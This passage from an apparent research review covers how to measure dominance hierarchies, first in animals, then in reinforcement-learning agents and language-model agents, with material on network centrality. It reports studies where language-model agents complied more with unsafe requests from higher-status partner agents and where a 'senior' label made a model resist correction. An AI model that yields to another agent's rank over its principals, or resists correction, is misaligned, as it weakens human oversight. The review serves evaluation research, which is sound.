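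Triangle transitivity avoids this bias, but it counts only complete trios, and if half of the dyads are missing at random, only about one trio in eight is complete. Null dyads also lower the steepness calculated from David's scores, a bias that *Reducing the bias due to unknown relationships in measuring the steepness* (2022) addresses.

### What ethologists do about it

The most common safeguard is a minimum amount of data. In *A practical guide for inferring reliable dominance hierarchies and estimating their uncertainty*, Sánchez-Tójar, Schroeder and Farine simulated contests in hierarchies of varying steepness and checked how well five methods recovered the ranks. They recommend at least 10 interactions per individual if the hierarchy is steep, and ideally 20. David's score and Elo ratings averaged over shuffled orders of the contests worked best unless the hierarchy was extremely steep.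 ADAGIO did worse, although it had beaten the older methods in simulations by Douglas and colleagues.

This guideline is for ranking the members of one group. It doesn't make groups of different sizes comparable, because it counts contests per individual, and the number of dyads grows much faster than the number of individuals. At 20 contests per agent, four agents have 80 contests, or about 13 per dyad, while 41 agents have 820 contests, or one per dyad. Both groups meet the guideline, but if the higher-ranked agent always wins, corrected steepness is 0.93 in the small group and 0.5 in the large one.

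Meeting the minimum of 10 results per species doesn't guarantee reliable ranks. Yitbarek and Philpott (2019), in *Arboreal twig-nesting ants form dominance hierarchies over nesting resources*, put two species of ant at a time in a tub with one hollow bamboo twig and checked a day later which species had moved in. They had 258 results for ten species, or 25.8 per species, and judged this adequate. But when they repeatedly split the results into two halves, each with about 13 per species, and ranked the species separately in each half, the correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.43 and ranged from about −0.12 to 0.85.

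Another check is the repeatability of Elo ratings when the order of interactions is shuffled. Repeatability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between individuals rather than between orders. *Aggressiveness predicts dominance rank in greylag geese* treats a value above 0.8 as a sign of a fairly steep hierarchy. The ants scored 0.58. Groups of house sparrows averaged 0.92, with 36 interactions per bird, in Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues (2018), *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias*.

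Repeatability across shuffled orders is a weaker test than splitting the data, because a lucky win remains a win in every order but might be reversed in a separate batch of contests. A low value can mean either that there are too few data or that the hierarchy is flat. *Hierarchies and Dominance Behaviors in European Pond Turtle (Emys orbicularis galloitalica) Hatchlings* reports very flat hierarchies in three groups of young turtles, even with between 119 and 182 interactions per animal.

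Researchers can recalculate a score on larger and larger random subsamples of the data to see whether it levels off. *Social dominance and cooperation in female vampire bats* did this with 1,023 contests over food in a captive colony. As the sample grew, h′ and triangle transitivity rose while directional consistency fell. All the samples came from the same bats over the same three months, so the amount of data caused these trends, not biology.

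The bat study's null model also accounts for the amount of data. It randomises only the direction of each event, so the randomised datasets had the same group size, null dyads and number of contests per dyad as the real one.

The females' h′ was 0.30. The chance value for 29 animals is 0.10, and even a strict order would have averaged only about 0.49, because about a third of the dyads never competed. Their directional consistency was 0.59, but the dyads that competed had only about three contests on average, and coin tosses would give 0.5 if every dyad had exactly three. Both scores were significantly above chance (p < 0.0002), but the hierarchy was weak.

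Shuffling events one at a time removes both the one-sidedness within pairs and any ranking. To test whether one-sided relationships also form a rank order, a researcher can keep each pair's win counts and randomly choose which member gets the higher one. Neither test can be used to compare the strength of hierarchy in two groups, because a longer record makes even a weak hierarchy statistically significant.

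### What carries over to AI agents

Ethologists can miss contests, but a complete log records them all, so a null dyad means that two agents never competed. The log may still not show why. The software may never have brought them together, the run may have ended too soon, or one agent may have avoided the other. The bat researchers raise this last possibility for their own data, since calls between bats might keep high- and low-ranking females from meeting at the feeders. Likewise, if an agent never challenges the leader, the matrix shows a zero for that pair, though their relationship may be the most settled in the population. Recording every opportunity to compete, as well as every contest, would help to distinguish these cases.

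The layout of the communication network can make a score meaningless. If 20 agents sit in a ring and each interacts only with its two neighbours, 170 of the 190 dyads never interact. h′ must fall between 0.13 and 0.16 whoever wins, and triangle transitivity cannot be calculated because there are no trios in which all three pairs interact.

Schedulers, the software that decides which agent acts next, can give some agents more contests than others. An agent that wins 80% of its contests against an opponent has a corrected win proportion of 0.75 after five contests and 0.79 after twenty, so the busier of two equally successful agents looks slightly more dominant. The effect on Elo ratings can be larger, because all agents start with the same rating and their ratings separate only as they compete. Turn limits have a similar effect if they cut off the agents that speak last.

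If agents learn during a run, the scores also depend on how long it lasts. Suppose two agents split their first 100 contests evenly, and then one of them wins every time. That agent has won 75% of contests after 200 and 95% after 1,000. The hierarchy looks steeper in the longer run even though the settled relationship is the same. Deleting contests at random from the longer log would not fix this, so the researcher has to compare the same stage of both runs.

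Several comparisons a safety evaluator might make are therefore unreliable. A lower h′ in a population of 50 agents than in one of 10 is not evidence that larger populations are less orderly, because the value expected by chance drops from 0.27 to 0.06. Adding agents while keeping the total number of contests fixed leaves fewer contests per dyad, which lowers corrected steepness and raises directional consistency. A short pilot run can't establish how steep the hierarchy will be in a long deployment. Published values for animals are also a poor basis for comparison, because the average steepness of about 0.8 in the primate survey depends on how long people watched the primates.

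The safest comparison is between populations of the same size, with the same network layout and schedule, at the same stage of the run. Even then, one model's agents may start more contests than another's. If so, the evaluator can randomly delete contests from the more active population until each dyad has as many as its counterpart, repeat the deletion many times, and check whether the difference between the two populations remains.

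## Do reinforcement-learning agents form pecking orders?

Reinforcement-learning agents form pecking orders in at least one game. Most of the evidence comes from the 300 Chicken Coop populations that Ram Rachum and four colleagues trained for *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Every population had six agents and followed the same schedule, and each dyad met about a hundred times between policy updates. The data therefore avoid the short records and null dyads (pairs with no recorded interactions) that distort many animal datasets.

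### The game and its measures

In the game of Chicken, two players choose at the same time between hawk (press ahead) and dove (give way). Chicken Coop extends the game to a group. In each episode, the software pairs the agents at random, and each pair plays one round. An agent sees only its opponent's number. The rewards are as follows, with A's first.

| | B plays dove | B plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
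| A plays dove | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| A plays hawk | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

An agent's best choice depends on p, the share of rounds in which its opponent plays hawk. Hawk earns 5(1 − p) − 10p on average and dove earns −2p, so hawk is better when p is below 5/13, or about 38%. If two agents both start at around 50%, both do better by playing dove. Once one of them drops below 38%, hawk becomes the better choice for the other, and the gap widens until one always plays hawk and the other always plays dove. Neither can then gain by changing alone, since the hawk would drop from 5 to 0 and the dove from −2 to −10.

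Rachum and colleagues define an agent's aggressiveness as the share of rounds in which it plays hawk. They define rapport as the difference between two agents' aggressiveness in the rounds they play against each other. If A plays hawk in 90% of those rounds and B in 20%, their rapport is 0.7. The researchers count a pair as a dominance relationship if its rapport is above 0.55, and the more aggressive agent is the dominant one.

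Rapport is closely related to directional consistency. An agent wins a round when it plays hawk and its opponent plays dove. Rounds in which both play hawk add equally to both agents' aggressiveness, so the gap in aggressiveness equals the difference in wins divided by the number of rounds. Directional consistency divides the same difference by the number of rounds that had a winner. The threshold of 0.55 is stricter than it looks because, if the agents choose independently, a dominant agent that barely passes it still wins at least 92% of the rounds that had a winner.

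### What the 300 populations did

Rachum and colleagues report that every population converged to a hierarchy. Agents ended up playing mostly hawk against some opponents and mostly dove against the others, so an agent that dominated three of its five opponents had an aggressiveness of about 0.6.

The 300 populations produced 248 distinct hierarchies, none of which appeared in more than three populations. Seventeen of the 248 contained a cycle, and the other 231 were strict orders.

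At least 249 of the 300 populations (83%) had a strict order. If coin tosses had decided which member of each pair was dominant, only about seven would have, because Landau calculated that just 720 of the 32,768 possible hierarchies among six members (2.2%) are strict orders. The paper reports 17 distinct cyclic hierarchies but not how many populations had one. Since none appeared more than three times, the total is at most 51. The number of populations with a strict order is probably close to 283, because repeats should be rare with more than 32,000 possible cyclic hierarchies.

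Which agent took which rank looks arbitrary. If 283 populations each drew one of the 720 strict orders at random, they would produce about 234 distinct orders, give or take five, and the study found 231. However, the test is coarse, because even if one agent had ranked first twice as often as chance predicts, the expected number would only drop to about 227.

The paper does not use h′ or steepness, but both can be roughly estimated. In a group of six, each cyclic trio lowers h′ by 0.11 from its maximum of 1. One population shown in the paper has a single agent at the top, then three in a cycle, then two more in order, so its h′ is 0.89 and its triangle transitivity is 0.8. If 283 populations had strict orders, the average h′ was between 0.95 and 0.99, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. Steepness in a strict order would have been at least 0.84 before the correction for the number of contests,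 and close to 1 if subordinates almost always yielded. Scores this close to the maximum would confirm that the populations were orderly but would hardly distinguish one from another.

### How much of this the game guarantees

The game's design makes one-sided dyads almost inevitable. Rachum and colleagues define a suitable game as one with exactly two stable outcomes, each better for a different agent, so any learner that reliably increases its reward should end up in one of them. The agents could not have taken turns playing hawk and dove, which would have earned each of them 1.5 points per round on average, because each saw only its opponent's number and couldn't tell whose turn it was.

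The game doesn't guarantee that the dyads will form a strict order. If the 15 dyads had settled independently, only 2.2% of the populations would have had one, so something must connect them. A likely reason is that each agent uses one neural network for all its opponents, so an update that makes it more hawkish towards B may also make it more hawkish towards C. Biologists call a similar pattern the winner effect, which *Game theory in biology* defines as a win making an individual more likely to beat opponents it has not met before. Random differences in the networks' initial hawkishness would also make a strict order more likely. The role of the shared network could be tested by giving each agent a separate network for every opponent, with separate random starting weights. The proportion of strict orders should then fall towards 2.2%.

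The researchers tested whether agents need to recognise each other. They replaced the opponent's identifying number with a random one in 0% to 100% of episodes, in steps of 10%, and trained ten populations at each level. The more accurately agents could identify their opponents, the higher their rapport.

Agents can become unequal without recognising each other, though. Suppose two agents always play hawk and four always play dove. Dove is the better choice for an agent that meets hawks in more than 38% of its rounds. Each dove meets a hawk in 40% of its rounds, and each hawk meets the other hawk in only 20%, so no agent gains by switching. Eight of the 15 dyads, those between a hawk and a dove, are then completely one-sided. But the two hawks clash whenever they meet, and the four doves have no order among themselves, so agents need to recognise their opponents for every dyad to settle.

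### Passing the order on to newcomers

Trained agents passed their hierarchy on to untrained ones. Rachum and colleagues took ten trained populations, moved up to four randomly chosen agents from each into a new population, filled the remaining places with untrained newcomers and trained the newcomers. They repeated this 30 times for each original population. They then counted how many pairs of newcomers had the same direction of dominance as the pairs of agents they had replaced. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median was 80%, whereas chance would give an average of 50%.

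The newcomers took over the numbers of the agents they replaced, and the experienced agents responded to those numbers. If a newcomer had a former subordinate's number, they played hawk against it from the first round, whatever it did. It lost 10 points when it challenged them and only 2 when it yielded, so it learned to yield. The paper describes this as enforcement, but the dominant agent doesn't have to intend any punishment, because hawk remains its best choice as long as the subordinate plays hawk in fewer than 38% of rounds.

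This mechanism can pass on only part of the order. Two experienced agents divide the other four ranks into those above both of them, those between them and those below both. They treat all newcomers within one of these bands roughly alike, so newcomers in the same band learn nothing from them about who should dominate whom. On average, half of the newcomers' dyads fall within a band. If those dyads settle by chance and the rest always match the original order, the median population reproduces five of its six dyads, or 83%. The observed 80% is close to that.

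At this fidelity the hierarchy would fade quickly, although the paper suggests that it could pass down an unlimited chain of populations. If each dyad had an 80% chance of keeping its direction at every handover, only about 61% would match the original after three. Over a single handover, though, replacing four of the six agents would not reset the hierarchy, which matters to someone running such a system.

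### The comparison with mice

Rachum and colleagues argue that their agents' hierarchies resemble those of real animals. Their main comparison was between 30 populations of twelve trained agents and 20 groups of twelve male mice that biologists had watched for 22 days. They devised a measure called rank linearity, the share of groups in which a single individual holds a given rank, rather than several tied in a cycle. In both the agents and the mice, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle.

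This is weak evidence because the researchers chose the learning rate that made the agents most similar to the mice, and that rate was fifteen times the one in the main experiment. The learning rate controls how far each update changes an agent's policy. They could have tested the resemblance more strictly by choosing the rate on half of the mouse groups and checking it on the other half.

The other problem is that the ends of a hierarchy are less prone to cycles than the middle even in random data. If coin tosses settle every pair in a group of twelve, the chance that one individual dominates all the others is 12/2¹¹, or 0.6%. The chance that there is also a clear second rank is about 90 times smaller, because another individual must dominate the remaining ten. The same odds apply at the bottom of the hierarchy. A similar pattern in mice and software therefore doesn't imply that similar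 processes produced it.

### Earlier simulated hierarchies

Biologists had been simulating how hierarchies form for decades, but with more of the behaviour written by hand. In DomWorld, which Charlotte Hemelrijk describes in *An individual-orientated model of the emergence of despotic and egalitarian societies*, agents group together and sometimes fight when they meet. Winning makes an agent more likely to win again, and losing makes it more likely to lose. Even agents that start out identical develop a hierarchy. However, they follow fixed rules for when to attack and when to flee, rather than learning to maximise a reward.

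DomWorld also shows how sensitive such results can be to the rules. *Analysis and Replication of Hemelrijk's DomWorld* finds that they depend on two assumptions: that any animal always has some chance of beating any other, and that upsets often change the ranks. Neither assumption holds for many social primates. The model is still useful for checking measurements, because its agents have a known internal fighting strength. *The construction of dominance order* uses it to test how well five ranking methods recover that strength from a matrix of wins and losses. Chicken Coop allows a more direct check, because a researcher can show a trained network each opponent's number and read off the probability that the network will play hawk, without counting any contests.

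SocDom, which the biologist Olof Leimar published in 2021, came closer to Chicken Coop. Its agents learn by reinforcement, though without neural networks, and simulated evolution shapes how they learn. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) describes a later model of the same kind, in which rewards depend on relative fighting ability. A high rank can therefore reflect strength, whereas Chicken Coop's agents have no underlying strengths and differ only by chance. In another related model, described in *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, evolution sets how far an agent generalises from one opponent to others. Such generalisation may explain Chicken Coop's strict orders, but there it is a by-product of the neural network.

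In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, Mao and Tino (2026) simulated agents that follow hand-written rules and inherit their abilities. Stable hierarchies formed reliably only when mutations were large enough. The rules make abler agents more likely to lead and let them have more offspring, so the study is about how inherited advantages build up, not whether agents that learn would form a ranking on their own.

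### Other algorithms and other games

All the Chicken Coop results come from one algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much a policy can change in a single update. In preliminary runs at higher learning rates, agents settled into a rank for a while and then moved to another, so a stable order may depend on slow learning. The released code, *Chicken Coop*, includes the command for each experiment, but no independent replication appears to have been published.

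The closest support from another algorithm comes from a single pair of agents. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a grid without colliding, using deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. Although their starting positions were symmetrical, one learned to go straight ahead and the other to wait or step aside. The agent that happened to reach its goal first during training became the aggressive one. This reproduces the one-sided relationship and the arbitrary choice of winner in a richer setting, but with only two agents, the study can't show whether a ranking would contain cycles.

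The outcome can be quite different with more agents and another reward. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had two to ten agents race repeatedly for one prize. A sole winner took the full prize, several simultaneous winners each got a small share, and nobody got anything if all the agents arrived at once. The researchers scored turn-taking from 0 to 1. Five agents trained with Q-learning scored 0.06, well below the 0.24 scored by agents that moved at random, even though the trained agents' total rewards were almost equal (0.96 out of 1 on a fairness scale).

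Papadopoulos and colleagues interpret the low scores to mean that access to the prize had become concentrated, which isn't the same as a pecking order. In one version with three agents, the win totals were almost equal, at 0.99 on the fairness scale, so no agent stayed on top for the whole run. Simultaneous arrivals, which Papadopoulos and colleagues think became more common late in training, also lower the score. The rewards may explain why no agent would settle for a subordinate role, since an agent that holds back gets nothing and one that competes can do no worse. In Chicken Coop, by contrast, an agent that yields to a hawk ends up eight points better off than if it fights. Learning agents can be expected to form dominance relationships only where a clash leaves them worse off than giving way.

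Agents that share a goal may have leaders without any contests. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, trained three agents to push a box past obstacles. They ranked the agents by how strongly each one's position and speed affected the others' actions, minus how strongly the others affected it. In one layout, the agent that started nearest the box led throughout in three of six runs with different seeds. In the other three, the lead changed between straight pushes and turns. But any difference in net score counts as a hierarchy under this method, and untrained networks would almost always have one too, so the shifts between phases of the task are more informative than the existence of a hierarchy.

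Aggression doesn't always lead to success, either. In Chicken Coop it does by design, because playing hawk against a dove always earns the most. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) placed learning agents in fixed social networks and had them play Harvest, a game in which they gather a shared resource and can fire at one another. In most of the networks, the agents with the most links tended to become more aggressive than the others and to gather the least. Ranking those agents by how often they attacked would have put some of the least successful at the top.

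## Do language-model agents defer to one another by rank?

Language-model agents defer by rank when someone tells them who outranks whom. There is little evidence yet that they form a rank order on their own, partly because few researchers have looked for one with suitable measures.

### Scoring deference in text

A conversation has no winner, so each study has to define deference for itself. A study could count an agent as deferring when it changes its answer towards its partner's, takes on a task the partner assigns, cites the partner in support of a claim, or drops a point after the partner fails to address it. An agent that replies "great point" and then keeps its own plan has deferred under some definitions but not others.

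A script can code numerical answers by comparing them before and after the exchange. Free text has to be read, and when there are thousands of messages, the reader is usually another language model, called a judge, which labels each message according to a written codebook. People then label a sample of the messages to check the judge's labels.

The raw rate of agreement can be misleading when deference is rare. Suppose a person and a judge each find it in 10 of 100 messages, but only five of those messages are the same. They agree on these five and on the 85 that neither marked, so their agreement is 90%. But two coders who each marked ten messages at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

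κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) used two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to code 13,786 messages from group chats among AI models, with an average kappa of 0.785 between them. One person also coded 609 of the messages, and the average kappa with Gemini was 0.73. It was higher for assigning a task to a named agent (0.80) than for agreeing with a named agent (0.69). The human check also showed that the automated coding had systematically mistaken messages that tagged every agent for attempts to cover for one that had crashed. Two judges can share an error like this, so a high kappa between them is evidence of reliability but not of validity.

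### Agents that are told their rank

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adapted a classic experiment on status among people. Two models read the same film review and separately rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1. Each then received its partner's credentials and both ratings, and gave a final rating. Barkett counted a model as deferring if its rating moved by more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating. Each of the six conditions had about 500 pairs. Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, and the others were GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model.

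| First model, second model | Labels | First deferred | Second deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-nano | Senior, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

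Labels alone produced a gap of 35 percentage points between identical models, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the wording. In a pilot that described only credentials and expertise, the gap was 6 points and not statistically significant. The final version named a "senior expert and team leader" and a "junior trainee" and stated whose judgement took precedence, so a junior model that gave way may just have been following an instruction.

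Barkett concludes that capability outweighs status when the models differ. GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model, deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its label, and calling it the senior partner did not make it dominant. But with equal labels, the stronger model deferred almost as often, so there was hardly any hierarchy between the two to begin with. The introductions also didn't say which model the partner was, so each model had to guess its partner's ability from a single rating. GPT-3.5-turbo may simply revise its answers readily. Barkett did not test two copies of it together, which would help to check this.

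A model also can't defer to a partner that gave the same rating, and Barkett's margins of error suggest that ratings often matched. If the models in each pair had deferred independently, the gap between their deference rates would have a margin of error of five or six points. For pairs with equal labels, the reported margin is about 1.5 points, which implies that in about 97% of trials either both models moved towards each other or neither did. Most pairs that disagreed probably compromised, while pairs that agreed had nothing to concede. Mixed pairs may therefore have deferred more than identical ones mainly because they disagreed more often.

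The senior label had the clearest effect. It cut GPT-4.1-nano's deference to GPT-3.5-turbo from 76% to 37%, while the junior label raised it by only about one percentage point. Designating a lead agent may therefore make that agent less willing to accept a correction. Barkett measured movement rather than accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the senior models were right to hold firm.

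*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested the effects of status in longer conversations. Six models played pairs of roles such as principal and teacher, or head chef and sous chef. In one test, an agent tried to change its partner's mind. In another, it made a request that the partner should have refused, sometimes for something as mild as a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged whether the partner gave in.

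All six models gave in more often to a higher-status partner. The difference was 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points for persuasion and 2.0 to 3.7 points for unsafe requests. With GPT-5 playing both roles, for example, persuasion succeeded in 18.2% of conversations when the persuader had the higher status and 15.7% when it had the lower status. Larger models tended to show smaller gaps in persuasion.

These differences are small compared with the judge's error rate. Three people reviewed a sample of its labels and agreed with 80% to 83% of them. They may have been lenient, because they were approving or rejecting the judge's answers instead of coding the conversations themselves. Random errors would make a real gap look smaller. But if the job titles biased the judge toward labeling teachers as giving in to principals, its errors could create a gap where none existed. Hiding the titles from the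 judge would remove that possibility.

Status did not become more important as the conversations went on. For Llama 3.1 8B, the persuasion gap was 6.1 points at the fifth turn and 5.7 at the fifteenth. There was no sign of anything like the winner effect in animals.

Vijjini and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by defining it in the prompt and asking the models not to show it. GPT-5's persuasion rate then fell below 2% for persuaders of both ranks. The instruction nearly eliminated the gap by making the agents almost impossible to persuade, so an evaluator who looked only at the gap would mistake this for a success.

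In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini attributes the behaviour to models copying human conversations. The article also reports that lower-status agents were more likely to match their partner's style of language, but the difference in the paper was small and not statistically significant.

The researchers assigned the ranks in both experiments, so the results show that agents are sensitive to rank but don't show that ranks emerge among them. Barkett's pairs also met only once, and a dominance relationship takes repeated meetings to form.

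### Groups without assigned ranks

El Kandoussi's chats come closer to testing emergence. In the main version, seven different models planned a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. The prompt told each agent only its own name and the names of the others. Across 208 runs in 12 versions of the experiment, the judges recorded behaviours such as assigning tasks, agreeing with others by name and commenting on the discussion.

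The agents took on different roles, and some assigned significantly more tasks than others. El Kandoussi compared their behaviour using cosine similarity, which here is 1 when two agents show the same mix of behaviours and 0 when they have none in common. Similarity averaged 0.56 in the mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of copies of one model.

El Kandoussi argues that the roles came from interaction, because agents working alone almost never showed these behaviours. But the codebook guarantees that result for leading and agreeing, because it counts a message only if it names another agent. Copies of the same model behaved very similarly, which suggests that much of the variety in mixed groups came from the models' own tendencies. If a rank order were emerging, copies of one model would also have to start behaving differently from one another.

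Assigning tasks is weak evidence of rank because the codebook doesn't record whether the other agent did the work. When the agents saw one another's real model names, some of which included the model's size, they assigned fewer tasks and behaved more alike, and no model took charge.

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to power. They simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds, with five seeds per condition. Two clans had six members each, and the other six agents had no family. In each round, the agents formed communities, made speeches, suggested how others should divide their labour and then chose their own work. Each community shared out what it produced.

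An agent's authority score is near 1 when other agents' final choices match its suggestions to them and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Plans an agent makes for itself are not counted. Authority stayed unequal throughout the simulation. The number of suggestions an agent made was the best predictor of its authority. Adding the agents' negotiating behaviour to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from about 11% to 70%. Ji and colleagues conclude that authority comes from setting the agenda.

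Part of this link follows from the definition, because an agent that makes no suggestions scores 0. A match also doesn't prove influence. If one agent tells a skilled farmer to farm and the farmer does so, the first agent's authority score rises even if the farmer would have farmed anyway. The agents soon settled into stable specialties, which made their choices easy to predict.

The evidence that authority lasted is also weak. The spread of scores can stay stable even if different agents are on top at different times. In a separate analysis, an agent's past authority did not significantly predict its later authority, with or without controlling for suggestions. This pattern is not a dominance hierarchy by the standard ethologists apply to animals.

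The built-in clans explain only some of the social structure. Ji and colleagues specified family membership, the agents' initial feelings about one another and a minimum level of protection for kin, so it is unsurprising that 34.2% of suggestions were within clans and only 6.9% were between them. The structure also relied heavily on a psychology that the researchers had designed. When they removed the parts of the software that handled emotion, moral judgement and social identity, suggestions between clans fell to 0.7% and average authority fell by 70%.

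Clan membership had no clear effect on authority beyond its link with making suggestions. When all agents had the same skills, identifying more strongly with the community was associated with more authority among clan members than among other agents. The coefficient for this difference fell from 0.603 to 0.114 and lost statistical significance once the analysis controlled for negotiating behaviour. These regressions have 540 observations, which matches one run of 18 agents over 30 rounds, so they can't show how much the result varied across the five seeds.

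Rank can also come from how a group divides its work. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared ways of organising groups of 4 to 256 agents. In the best of the four main methods, agents worked in a fixed order. Each saw the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or sat out. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this method scored 0.875 for quality, against 0.767 when one agent assigned all the roles. But in another test, the weaker GLM-5 did worse when it chose its own roles than when it had fixed ones.

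Dochkina reports that hierarchies formed spontaneously and stayed shallow, with depth rising from 1.0 to 2.0 as the groups grew. These are hierarchies of tasks, and an agent can build on another's work without deferring to it in a disagreement. Because the agents worked in a fixed order, later agents could see earlier agents' work but not the reverse, so within a task an agent could influence only those that came after it. If every agent built on the work of all those before it, a table of who built on whom would have a Landau's h of 1, a perfect rank order that came entirely from the schedule.

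### From deference to an interaction matrix

A researcher can record deference in an interaction matrix by noting each agent's position before and after a disagreement. If B adopts A's position and A keeps it, A wins, and the cell in A's row and B's column goes up by one. If both agents change position or neither does, there is no winner.

Barkett's results show how much this rule matters. When identical models were labelled senior and junior, the margin of error implies that only the junior yielded in about 35% of trials and only the senior yielded in 1% or fewer. The matrix would contain about 175 wins for the senior and almost none for the junior, so directional consistency would be close to 1. When the models had equal labels, only about 11 of 497 trials would have a winner. Awarding the win to whichever model moved less would fill the matrix, but it would also count many near-even compromises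 as defeats.

Pairs like Barkett's are too small to measure linearity. A suitable experiment might use six or more copies of one model, with neutral names and no assigned ranks. The agents would need to remember their earlier exchanges, or no relationship could develop. Each pair should face the same number of disagreements, with the speaking order randomised so that the schedule cannot create a ranking. The researcher could then compute h′ and steepness and compare them with a null model, as ethologists do.

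The logs of existing experiments may already contain some of this information. Ji and colleagues' agents stated a plan for their own work before making a final choice, so a move from that plan towards another agent's suggestion could count as yielding. Because the clans made few suggestions to each other, many pairs would have little or no data, and h′ would be too low. El Kandoussi has published the chat transcripts, which a researcher could recode to find out who carried out tasks that others assigned. Deference is harder to identify among Dochkina's agents, because an agent that sits out may be deferring to better-qualified colleagues or may have nothing to add. In groups of 256, about 45% sat out, so on a single task about 70% of pairs would include at least one idle agent.

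No published study appears to have computed linearity or steepness from deference among language-model agents. The nearest equivalents are performance ratings, such as Bailey's and the Bradley–Terry ranking of 39 AI models across ten games in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026). Neither measures whether one agent gave way to another.

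## What do centrality and inequality scores say about power?

Researchers can build a communication network directly from a log of who addressed whom, whereas to count deference, someone has to read each exchange and judge who gave way. Centrality scores are therefore easy to compute, and researchers have used them to describe some language-model agents as influential or even as an elite. But the scores reflect different ideas of power and can give completely different results for the same agent.

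### Four ways to be central

In the formulas below, n is the number of agents, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if there is a link from agent i to agent j and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Score of agent i | Idea of power behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | kᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ | Having many contacts |
| Betweenness | Σ gₛₜ(i)/gₛₜ, over all pairs s, t of other agents | Controlling what passes between others |
| Eigenvector centrality | xᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ aⱼᵢxⱼ | Having well-connected contacts |
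| PageRank | pᵢ = (1 − d)/n + d Σⱼ aⱼᵢpⱼ/kⱼ | Getting attention from prominent agents that address few others |

In the betweenness formula, gₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and gₛₜ(i) is the number of those paths that run through agent i. In eigenvector centrality, each agent's score is the sum of its neighbours' scores divided by λ, the network's largest eigenvalue. In PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, each agent passes on its score in equal shares to the agents it addresses. The constant d is the fraction of the score passed on this way, usually 0.85, and the remaining 15% is split equally among all agents.

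The direction of messages matters. An agent that writes to 50 others and never gets a reply has an out-degree of 50 and an in-degree of 0.

Suppose A, B and C form a triangle, E, F and G form another, and D connects the two with links to C and E. All links run both ways.

| Agent | Links | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality (highest = 1) | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 9 | 0.85 | 0.125 |
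| C and E | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.183 |
| A, B, F and G | 2 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.127 |

D has the highest betweenness because all nine pairs with one agent in each triangle are connected only through it. But it has only two links and the lowest PageRank. C and E each split their PageRank among three neighbors, so D gets a third of each one's score, while A gets a third of C's and half of B's.

Betweenness is the relevant measure for an evaluator who worries that one agent could censor or alter what two teams tell each other. It assumes that messages take the shortest path and that no agent can open a new channel. If C can write to E directly, D's position gives it little power. On a shared message board, no agent has to relay messages. A path in the log may also never have carried information from end to end, for example if C wrote to D about one matter and D wrote to E about another.

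### One dominant agent or general inequality

The sociologist Linton Freeman proposed a way to turn centrality scores into a single score for a whole network. For degree, it is

centralisation = Σ(k_max − kᵢ)/((n − 1)(n − 2))

where k_max is the highest degree in the network. The denominator is the largest value the sum can take, which happens in a star, where one hub is linked to everyone and nobody else is linked to each other. In a star of six agents, the hub has five links and the others have one each. The sum is 5 × 4 = 20, the denominator is 5 × 4 = 20, and centralisation is 1.

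The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income, compares every agent with every other:

G = ΣᵢΣⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² × mean of x)

The Gini coefficient is half the average gap between the scores of two randomly drawn agents, divided by the mean score. In the six-agent star, the hub's degree differs by 4 from that of each of the other five agents. The double sum counts each gap twice, so it equals 40. The mean degree is 10/6, so the denominator is 2 × 6² × 10/6 = 120 and the Gini coefficient is only 0.33.

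The score is low because every link has two ends, so the hub cannot have more than half of the total degree. For a star of n agents, the Gini coefficient is (n − 2)/(2n), which is below 0.5 for any n.

Now suppose three of the six agents form a triangle and the other three have no links at all. The Gini coefficient rises to 0.5, but centralisation falls to 0.3 because no agent stands out from the other two in the triangle. An evaluator looking for a single point of failure should therefore report centralisation, since the star can score as more equal on the Gini coefficient.

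Even a centralisation of 1 does not prove that the hub has power. The hub might be a dispatcher that forwards messages without discretion, and an agent whose vote can never change the result has no voting power, however many links it has.

### When weaker models become central

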